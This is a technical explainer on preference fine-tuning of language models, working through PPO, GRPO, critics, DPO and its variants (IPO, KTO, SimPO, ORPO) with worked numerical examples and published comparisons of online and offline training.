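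Testing a reward model on the kind of task the policy will face also helps. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. A general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar claim for a benchmark of individual users' preferences. In both cases the new benchmark resembled the final evaluation more closely than the other benchmarks did, so neither is likely to be a better predictor in general.

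The most direct way to compare reward models is to train a policy with each one. *EnGRICH* trained four policies for 100 steps each, with the same prompts, starting model and settings but different reward models, and evaluated the policies with judges unrelated to any of the reward models. A short run like this takes far more compute than a benchmark, but the results above suggest that little else would settle a choice between two decent reward models.

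### One step of PPO

Reinforcement learning on language models mostly uses *policy gradients*. The policy writes an answer, the algorithm estimates the answer's quality, and training changes the parameters so that tokens in good answers become more likely and tokens in bad answers less likely. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate quality and how they limit the size of each change. PPO, the most elaborate of the common algorithms, uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a *critic*, which is usually about as large as the policy.

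Each optimisation step begins with a batch of prompts. The prompts don't need labels, and Ouyang and colleagues used a set of 31,000 unlabelled customer prompts. The policy generates an answer to each prompt in the batch, and the system records the probability the policy assigned to each token. The reward model then gives each finished answer a single score.

The KL penalty is then subtracted from the reward model's score. Suppose an answer scores 1.4, and its log-probability is −42 under the policy and −50 under the reference model. The penalty is β times the difference of 8. At β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.4 and the net reward is 1.0.

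A net reward of 1.0 is good if the policy usually gets 0.6 on this prompt and poor if it usually gets 2. The critic provides this baseline. At each token, it takes the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the net reward still to come. The *advantage* of a token is the net reward from that token onward minus the critic's prediction just before it. If the critic predicted 0.6 at the start and the answer got 1.0, the first token has an advantage of 0.4.

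The critic can also assign credit within an answer. Suppose its prediction drops from 0.6 to 0.2 after the policy writes a wrong date, but the answer still earns 1.0. (For simplicity, this counts the whole penalty at the end.) Based on the final result, the date has an advantage of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so training would encourage it. Based on the critic's next prediction, the advantage is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so training would discourage it. The second estimate is much more useful if the critic is right about the date, but otherwise it repeats the critic's error. PPO usually blends the two using generalised advantage estimation, where a parameter λ sets the blend, from full reliance on the critic's next prediction at 0 to the final result alone at 1.

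The last part of the step is the update itself. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising this quantity:

average over tokens of min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

- ρ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. It equals 1 before the first update.
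- A is the token's advantage.
- ε sets how far ρ can move before the incentive stops, typically 0.2.
- clip replaces any value of ρ below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and any value above 1 + ε with 1 + ε.
- min takes the smaller of the two products.

If a token starts with probability 0.10 and has an advantage of 1, then with ε = 0.2, raising its probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further does not. If the advantage is −1, lowering the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.08. The min matters when the probability has moved the wrong way. If updates to other tokens have raised the probability of the token with advantage −1 to 0.15, the unclipped product is −1.5 and the clipped product is −1.2. The objective uses the unclipped product, which still changes with ρ, so training continues to lower the token's probability.

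Clipping lets the algorithm make several updates from the same answers, which saves time because generating answers is slow. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Without any limit on the updates, the average score was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. With clipping, the average was 0.82 at ε = 0.2, 0.76 at ε = 0.1 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3. The method is also used on language models, but these scores don't carry over to them because the tests used small networks to control simulated robots.

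In RLHF, clipping discourages large moves away from the policy that generated the current batch. Many small moves could still take the policy very far from where it started, so a KL penalty is used to discourage that.

The critic trains alongside the policy by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards the answers earned. The updated policy then generates answers to the next batch of prompts.

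### What REINFORCE and GRPO remove

REINFORCE is the older, simpler algorithm that PPO descends from. In its usual form for language models, it has no critic or clipping. It treats the whole answer as a single action and multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the reward minus a *baseline*, such as the average reward of recent answers. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the gradient correct on average, and a good one makes it much less noisy. In the leave-one-out version, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others.

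GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, also drops the critic but keeps the clipped objective. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, while the second answer's reward doesn't push its probability either way.

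Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the third answer contains one false sentence among nine true ones, all ten sentences become less likely. The algorithm relies on true sentences appearing more often in better answers, so that the errors cancel out over many groups. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a version in which the KL penalty is a separate term in the objective rather than part of the reward used to compute the advantages.

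Dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny differences in score into large advantages. If the four scores had been 1.01, 1.00, 0.995 and 0.995, the advantages would have been the same, even though these scores barely differ. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which would give advantages of 0.01, 0, −0.005 and −0.005. The problem is small when rewards are only 0 or 1, because a group of 16 answers with mixed results always has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. Scores from a conventional reward model have no such minimum, so the problem matters more in preference fine-tuning than in mathematics. If all the answers in a group get the same score, the model learns nothing from that group with either version.

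### When the critic is worth its cost

After DeepSeek's success with GRPO, most open projects stopped using critics. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, an ICLR 2026 paper, calls the shift "largely pragmatic", since critics take a lot of compute to train and often fail when an answer is long and the only reward comes at the end. It proposes using several small critics instead of one large one. Other researchers have also reported good results with critics, but usually for one batch size and a narrow range of tasks.

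The most systematic comparison so far is *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, November 2026), from Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI. It reports more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The researchers gave PPO and GRPO the same starting policy, the same number of answers per update and the same update rule, which differed from PPO's usual clipping. They varied the batch size and how heavily PPO relied on the critic's intermediate predictions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter one on computer-terminal tasks of up to 64 turns. The table gives average test scores in percent.

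| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, lighter reliance on the critic | PPO, heavy reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 42.4 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 46.3 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 46.9 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | not tested |
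| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | not tested |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | not tested |

The critic helped at small batch sizes, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. Wei and colleagues explain this with two properties of each method's gradient. The first, c, is how closely its average direction matches the direction that would really improve the policy, with 1 for a perfect match. The second, ν, measures how noisy it is. For a batch of B answers, the expected match is roughly

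c / √(1 + ν/B)

Larger batches reduce the noise but can't raise the match above c. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000, while PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 500, because its critic removes noise but introduces some error. With 100 answers per batch, PPO has the better match, at 0.37 against 0.30. With 10,000, GRPO has the better match, at 0.95 against 0.88. They are equal at about 1,600 answers. When the researchers measured real gradients in two simulated control tasks, the formula's typical error was 0.015 or less. They didn't run this check on the language models, where the formula should be less accurate.

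Harder tasks have noisier gradients, so GRPO needs larger batches to catch up with PPO. In a pendulum-balancing task, GRPO needed a batch size of 4 to overtake PPO that relied heavily on the critic when an attempt lasted 5 moves, 256 when it lasted 25, and 65,536 when it lasted 200. On the longest version of a harder task, controlling a simulated runner, PPO that relied less on the critic was still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size. De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) had similarly found that methods without a critic did worse than PPO in classical control tasks, except when attempts were short.

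Whether PPO or GRPO needs less compute also depends on scale. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update roughly matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. PPO's figure excludes about 50 hours spent preparing the critic, which several runs shared. A team doing a single run would need about 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. At 2,048 answers per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute.

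These results may not apply to preference fine-tuning. The language models were trained with rewards from automatic checks and no KL penalty. Only one language model was tested per task, and the terminal results come from a single training run at each setting. The critics also saw the correct answers or the grading tests, which don't exist for most preference tasks, though in mathematics a critic without this help did nearly as well. Preference tasks are usually more like answering a single mathematics problem than working through a long terminal session. If the mathematics results do apply, a team that can generate several hundred answers per update probably loses little by leaving out the critic.

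### Signs that a run is going wrong

The reward almost always rises during training, because raising it is the whole purpose of the algorithm. What matters is whether evaluations independent of the reward model rise too. In *R-Align*, researchers trained policies with two reward models that had similar benchmark scores. The reward went up in both runs, but in one of them the outside evaluations collapsed. Someone watching only the reward would have thought that both runs were going well. When the reward rises and outside evaluations stay flat or fall, the likely cause is over-optimisation, and the remedy is to go back to an earlier checkpoint. (A later section covers how much optimisation a reward model can stand.)

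Answers often get longer early in training, because many reward models favour long answers. Some of this growth may be real improvement, for instance if the SFT model left out things that users needed. A developer can check by comparing old and new answers of similar length. If the new answers win only when they are longer, the policy has mostly learned to write more.

The KL divergence from the reference model should grow gradually as the policy learns. A sudden jump means that a few updates have changed the policy a great deal, often because the learning rate is too high or because the policy has found a type of answer that the reward model scores far too highly. Reading a sample of answers from before and after the jump usually shows which. Schulman and colleagues tested a way to adjust the weight of a penalty on the KL divergence between successive policies automatically. The weight doubled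 when an update produced more than 1.5 times the target divergence and halved when it produced less than two-thirds of the target. This worked somewhat less well than clipping in their robotics tests, but the same method can control the divergence from a reference model.

Answers can also lose their variety, so that the policy gives nearly the same reply to a prompt each time, or opens every reply in the same way. A reward model that strongly prefers one of several equally good answers encourages this, which is why the ties in RewardBench 2 are relevant to training. The usual measure of variety is entropy, the policy's average uncertainty about its next token, and Schulman and colleagues suggest adding a small entropy bonus to the objective. GRPO users can also monitor the standard deviation of rewards within each group, which the algorithm computes anyway. As it approaches zero, the remaining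 differences in reward are increasingly noise from the reward model, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that noise into full-sized updates.

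## Direct preference optimisation and its variants

PPO and GRPO need a trained reward model and new answers from the policy throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to pursue the same objective without either, by training the policy on preference pairs with a loss almost identical to the one used to train a reward model. According to Lambert, developers took a few months to discover that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, an open chat model from October 2023, was the first of many popular models to use DPO.

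### Deriving the loss

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, and ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it. The RLHF objective is to maximise

average over the policy's answers of [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/ref(y)) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

average of [ log(π(y)/ref(y)) − r(y)/β ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into one:

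average of log( π(y) / (ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)) )

This would be a KL divergence if the values in the denominator added up to 1 over all answers. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z, turns them into probabilities:

π⋆(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π⋆) − log Z. Z doesn't depend on the policy, so only the KL term matters. It is smallest when the policy equals π⋆, which is therefore the optimal policy.

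Researchers knew this result before DPO, but it was hard to use because Z is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(y) = β log(π⋆(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is still there, but the Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z, and it cancels:

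P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ( β × [ log(π⋆(chosen)/ref(chosen)) − log(π⋆(rejected)/ref(rejected)) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 0.2 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24. Multiplying β by the log-ratios of optimal to reference probabilities gives 0.093 and −0.107. Each value is lower than the original reward by β log Z (0.107), so the difference between them is still 0.2.

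The optimal policy is unknown, so DPO puts the policy being trained in its place and adjusts it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The expression in square brackets is then the *margin*, m, and the loss for one pair is

DPO loss = −log σ(β × m) = log(1 + e^(−βm))

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the reward model's score replaced by β log(π(y)/ref(y)), often called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, as long as the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. Any reward function can be written in this form by adding a term that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

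In the standard procedure, the SFT model generates pairs of answers, annotators label which answer in each pair they prefer, and the same SFT model is used as the reference model. If the answers came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use it as the reference model, to bring the reference closer to the source of the data. Lambert points out that the reference model's probabilities don't change, so developers can compute them once before training.

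### What one update does

The gradient of the loss has a simple form. Each step of training moves the parameters in the direction

β × σ(−βm) × [ gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected) ]

The part in brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward model training, the factor σ(−βm) gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

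Suppose the chosen answer's log-ratio to the reference is +2 and the rejected answer's is −3. The chosen answer is then about 7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The margin m is 2 − (−3) = 5. At β = 0.1, βm is 0.5, so the modelled probability of the annotator's choice is 0.62, the loss is 0.47 and the weight on the gradient is 0.38. The table shows the same calculation for other margins.

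| Margin | Modelled probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.993 |
| −5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Training starts at a margin of 0 because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. The weight matters because it shrinks as the policy learns a pair. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a baseline that raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's without this weight. Some of its summaries of Reddit posts were mostly the word "when" repeated dozens of times. The researchers attribute this to lowering probabilities without limit.

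A positive margin means only that the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one is higher under the policy than under the reference model. The rejected answer may still be more probable. If the reference model gave it 1,000 times the probability of the chosen answer, a margin of 5 would still leave it about 7 times as probable. Both probabilities can also fall while the margin grows, which is important in reasoning tasks.

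### What the equivalence with RLHF requires

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. It relies on conditions that real training meets only partly.

One condition is that Bradley–Terry scores explain the annotators' choices, which fails when preferences are circular or groups of annotators have opposite tastes. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a result that pairwise choices can't reveal which groups exist, and that identifying them takes rankings of at least three answers. But RLHF normally makes the same assumption when it trains the reward model, so a failure of that assumption doesn't by itself favour RLHF. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that the two methods' optima coincide under more general conditions. When the assumption fails,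 both methods lose the assurance that their shared optimum is a policy people would prefer.

The policy must also be able to reach the optimum. In theory it can give any probability to any answer, but in a neural network a change that affects one answer affects many others. When the network can't represent the optimum, DPO and RLHF may produce different policies. Developers also stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. PPO applies the KL penalty to every batch, but Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, so a policy that stops short of it may be further from the reference model than expected from β.

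The condition that fails most clearly is that the data must cover the relevant answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the dataset only compares A with B. Consider two policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | Margin of A over B | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
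| Second | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 1.23 |

The DPO loss is the same for both policies, even though the second nearly always gives C, an answer that no annotator has judged. PPO would generate C many times and adjust its probability using the reward model's score and the KL penalty. According to theoretical work that Raheja and Pochhi summarise, offline methods such as DPO need data that cover the answers any policy might give, while online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the optimal policy's answers. The online advantage still depends on the reward model scoring C sensibly.

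The log-ratio is a poor guide to an answer's quality when the reference model's probability for that answer, ref(y), is extremely small, as it can be for answers written by a very different model. The formal requirement is that ref(y) be positive, which holds because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every sequence of tokens.

### IPO: a limit on how far each pair can push

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) because DPO can overfit when preferences look certain. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives B a probability of zero, however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect.

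Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so most preferences look unanimous in the data even though few are. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, DPO's optimal margin at β = 0.1 is log(0.8/0.2)/0.1, or about 14, when the data include everyone's votes, but it is infinite when they include only a single vote for A.

RLHF is partly protected from this. In theory, reward models trained on the same labels should also give infinite scores, but regularisation and short training keep them finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the final policy near the reference model, and that DPO loses this benefit by skipping the reward model.

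Their remedy is to change what the policy maximises. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison, which rise by 0.4 when the chance of winning goes from 50% to 60%, but by 2.3 when it goes from 99% to 99.9%. IPO maximises the chance of winning itself, minus the same KL penalty. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the penalty always has some force. The resulting loss for one pair is

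IPO loss = ( m − 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. The pair in the worked example has already reached it, so IPO stops changing the policy on that pair and would reduce the margin if it grew further. DPO would keep increasing the margin, with a weight of 0.38. If 80% of labels favour A and 20% favour B, IPO's targets are +5 and −5, and its loss is lowest at their weighted average, a margin of 3. The same β implies very different margins in the two methods, so developers can't simply reuse a value from one in the other.

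A drawback of the fixed target is that a policy with zero IPO loss can still favour the rejected answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens when the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than the target margin. At β = 0.1, this means the reference model gives the rejected answer more than 148 times the probability of the preferred one. Gaps this large aren't unusual for whole answers, because an answer's probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues supported their theory with experiments on problems with a handful of possible actions, not on language models.

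### KTO: single answers labelled good or bad

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) raised a different problem in *KTO*, that preference pairs are scarce and expensive. A product collects many separate judgements, such as a thumbs-up on one answer and a thumbs-down on another, but seldom collects judgements of two answers to the same prompt. The KTO loss is designed for these separate judgements. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

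Let R = log(π(y)/ref(y)) be an answer's log-ratio, and let z be the reference point. The loss is

- a × [ 1 − σ(β(R − z)) ] for a good answer
- b × [ 1 − σ(β(z − R)) ] for a bad answer

The weights a and b are 1 by default. With β = 0.1 and z = 1, a good answer with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of 0.48, and a bad answer with a log-ratio of −3 has a loss of 0.40.

KTO compares every answer in a batch with the same value, z, whereas DPO compares each chosen answer with a rejected one. In principle, z is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Estimating this properly would require the policy to generate answers, which is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a batch with the answer to another prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. If training makes the policy more likely to produce all sorts of answers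 like those in the data, z rises too and the loss barely improves, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes good answers to lower the loss.

To test whether KTO depends on paired answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt from a public dataset, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those in the dataset 63% of the time, compared with 65% when KTO used all the data, a difference within the margin of error. They recommend adjusting the weights when the numbers of good and bad answers differ, so that the good answers have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With ten bad answers for every good one, each bad answer would have a weight of b = 1 and each good answer a weight a between 10 and 15.

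KTO also treats surprising labels differently from DPO. If an answer labelled good has a log-ratio 50 below the reference point, its gradient at β = 0.1 is less than 3% of the maximum, whereas DPO gives nearly full weight to a pair with a margin of −50. The small gradient helps if the label is wrong, but it also means that KTO may never learn from difficult examples with correct labels.

Another argument for KTO is that when annotators disagree, DPO's optimal policy can favour the answer that the minority prefers, as Ethayarajh and colleagues prove. For instance, suppose 60% of annotators prefer A, but the reference model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.7. At β = 1, the optimal policy chooses B 61% of the time. This seems a weak objection to DPO in particular, since RLHF has the same optimum and the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model.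 At β = 0.1, the reference model would have to favour B by about 58 to 1 for the optimal policy to favour it too.

### SimPO: average probability without a reference model

DPO trains on the ratio of the model's probabilities to the reference model's, but the model uses only its own probabilities when it writes an answer. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. It proposed using that average as the reward, which also saves the memory and computation the reference model requires.

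Let A(y) be the average log-probability of the tokens in answer y. The loss is

SimPO loss = −log σ( s × A(chosen) − s × A(rejected) − γ )

where s is a scale factor and γ is the amount by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. (Meng and colleagues write s as β, but it isn't a weight on staying close to a reference model.) Raising γ improved the answers up to a point and then made them worse.

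The average is necessary because a total log-probability falls with every extra token. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens averaging −1.0 and the rejected one has 100 averaging −1.2, the totals are −200 and −120. A loss based on totals would have to raise the longer answer's probability enormously to put it ahead. In DPO, subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes most of this effect. SimPO has no reference model, so it compares averages, and on these the chosen answer is already ahead by 0.2. With s = 2 and γ = 1, the reward difference is 0.4, which is still less than γ, and the loss is 1.04. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model produced longer and worse answers.

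SimPO's loss has no KL penalty, even an implicit one, so it loses the connection to the RLHF objective. Meng and colleagues report that the policy still stayed close to its starting point, and attribute this to small learning rates, varied data and language models' general resistance to forgetting. This was observed in their training runs and might not hold with a higher learning rate or a narrower dataset.

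### ORPO: imitation and preference in one stage

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes both the separate SFT stage and the reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) motivated the method in *ORPO* by showing a weakness of SFT. When they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, the probability of the rejected answers rose about as fast as that of the chosen ones. SFT had taught the model to write this kind of dialogue, but not which replies were better.

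ORPO therefore adds a penalty for the rejected answer to the SFT loss. Let G(y) = e^(A(y)), the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and let odds(y) = G(y)/(1 − G(y)). The loss is

ORPO loss = −log G(chosen) + λ × log( 1 + odds(rejected)/odds(chosen) )

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, and λ weights the comparison term. If G is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, their odds are 1 and 0.67. The SFT term is then 0.69 and the comparison term is 0.51. Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, which gives a total loss of 0.74, most of it from the SFT term.

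ORPO trains the model to imitate the chosen answer as well as to prefer it, so the chosen answer has to be good enough to copy. DPO can learn from a pair of mediocre answers, because it uses only the preference between them.

### Iterative and online DPO

All these losses can use a fixed dataset, but then the coverage problem remains and gets worse as the policy changes. Iterative DPO addresses this by having the policy write new pairs in rounds:

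1. The current policy generates several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model, an AI judge or human annotators score them.
3. The developer takes the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the next round starts from the result.

Meng and colleagues used one round of this procedure to make part of their training data. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and the worst. When a stronger reward model did the ranking, results improved significantly. The quality of the ranking model therefore matters in iterative DPO too, although the policy never trains directly on its scores.

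The developer must also choose the reference model for each round. Keeping the original SFT model preserves the original objective, while replacing it with the latest policy lets the policy move further each time. With replacement, if the rewards stayed the same and every round reached its optimum, each round would multiply an answer's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, apart from a normalising constant. Running n rounds would then be equivalent to running one round at β/n, so six rounds at β = 0.1 would equal one at about 0.017.

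Online DPO generates and judges new pairs throughout training. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a result that, with the IPO loss, this is a form of self-play. The policy competes against itself and moves towards an equilibrium, where no change in its answers would improve their win rate after accounting for the KL penalty. This equilibrium is well defined even when preferences form a cycle and no Bradley–Terry scores can fit them.

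Generating and judging answers is much of the work that DPO was meant to avoid. Raheja and Pochhi describe a compromise that takes less work, hybrid preference optimisation, which applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on answers sampled from the current policy. Those answers need no labels. In the example with answers A, B and C, the penalty would differ between the two policies that have the same DPO loss, but it wouldn't measure whether C is a good answer.

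## Choosing between a reward model and direct optimisation

A team with an SFT model and a set of preference pairs has to choose between DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model. DPO is simpler and takes less compute to run, but a reward model can score any output the current policy generates.

### The case for each route

The best argument for DPO is that a reward model adds no human judgement, because it learns from the same preference pairs that DPO would use. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that in ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, every new attempt receives a true reward. If labels are the bottleneck, it isn't obvious that scoring new answers with a model trained on those labels should help.

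DPO is also easier to get working. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most supposedly aligned models had been through only SFT.

The best argument for a reward model is that it can generalise from the labels to answers outside the dataset. Suppose annotators consistently rejected answers with invented citations, and halfway through training the policy starts inventing statistics. A reward model may score the answers with invented statistics low because they resemble the rejected ones. Offline DPO never trains on these new answers. A reward model can also score answers to unlabelled prompts, and it can be larger than the policy. Lambert adds that the dataset and β fix DPO's final distance from the reference model in advance, whereas online training measures the divergence on new answers and can adjust the penalty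 as it goes. In a DeepMind experiment covered in a later section, updates without a reward model were not competitive.

Removing the reward model does little to protect DPO from reward exploitation. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that any policy PPO finds by optimising a reward model learned from the preference pairs also minimises the DPO loss, even if that policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. The DPO loss also has minima that PPO can't reach, where the policy favours answers outside the dataset, as in the earlier example with answers A, B and C.

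### How large the difference was in 2024

Most well-known comparisons date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Xu and colleagues reported the largest advantage for PPO, on competitive programming with the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. On the APPS benchmark, a problem counts as solved if one of five programs passes. On CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs, filters them with the public tests and submits ten. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

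| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO | not tested | not tested | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

After one pass over the CodeContests pairs, the DPO model wrote a lot of meaningless code. But these results don't compare DPO with a reward model, because PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases and was almost free of error. DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, not from the model's own attempts. Iterative DPO used the model's own programs, labelled by the same tests, but still did worse than SFT. On APPS, however, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer whenever all five attempts failed, so much of that data may also have been unlike the model's own writing.

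PPO's lead also depended on tuning. The team's first version solved only 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT model's score, so PPO initially appeared to make the model worse. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%.

In ordinary dialogue, where PPO did use a learned reward model, the gap was smaller. GPT-4 preferred the PPO policy's answers 42% of the time and the DPO policy's 30%, and the rest were ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% to 28%. On a safety dataset, DPO's result depended heavily on the starting model. When it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions, 55.4% of its answers were safe. Giving that model SFT on the dataset's safe answers first raised this to 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, level with PPO, but the answers scored much lower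 for helpfulness.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) tested a wider range of skills and found a modest advantage for PPO. The study used each method to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model, and averaged the resulting models' scores over six categories of skill, covering 11 benchmarks. PPO beat DPO on all five datasets compared, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, averaging 0.7. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena votes from 2023, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

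The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. DPO on 14 datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, while the SFT model scored 56.8. The two lowest averages came from Chatbot Arena data, which made the model much less safe, so part of this range reflects data that a careful team wouldn't use alone. But even two respectable datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, differed by 2.9 points, about four times the average difference between the algorithms.

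Ivison and colleagues ranked data first in importance, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in PPO. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average score from 62.2 to 62.8, and adding more mathematics and coding prompts lowered it slightly. The ranking changes for a team that cares about a single skill. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, PPO with a large reward model and prompts from the benchmark's training set raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. Offline DPO can't use such prompts until somebody collects and labels answers to them.

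### Why fresh answers help

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, investigated why online training does better than offline training when both start from the same labels. They used the IPO loss for both, so the runs differed only in where the answers came from. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human annotators, relabelled four public datasets and later evaluated the trained policies. Offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the relabelled pairs. Online runs trained a second preference model on those pairs and used it to evaluate the policy's new answers.

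At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online policies generally won more comparisons than offline ones, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. This was true even though learning rate, β and training length were tuned only for the offline runs.

Online training might outperform offline training because it covers a wider range of answers. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy offline on the result. On most datasets the wider coverage barely helped, although light shuffling did little harm. The answers apparently need to resemble what the policy would write at about the time it trains on them. Higher-quality answers didn't close the gap either. When both answers in every pair came from the finished online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model.

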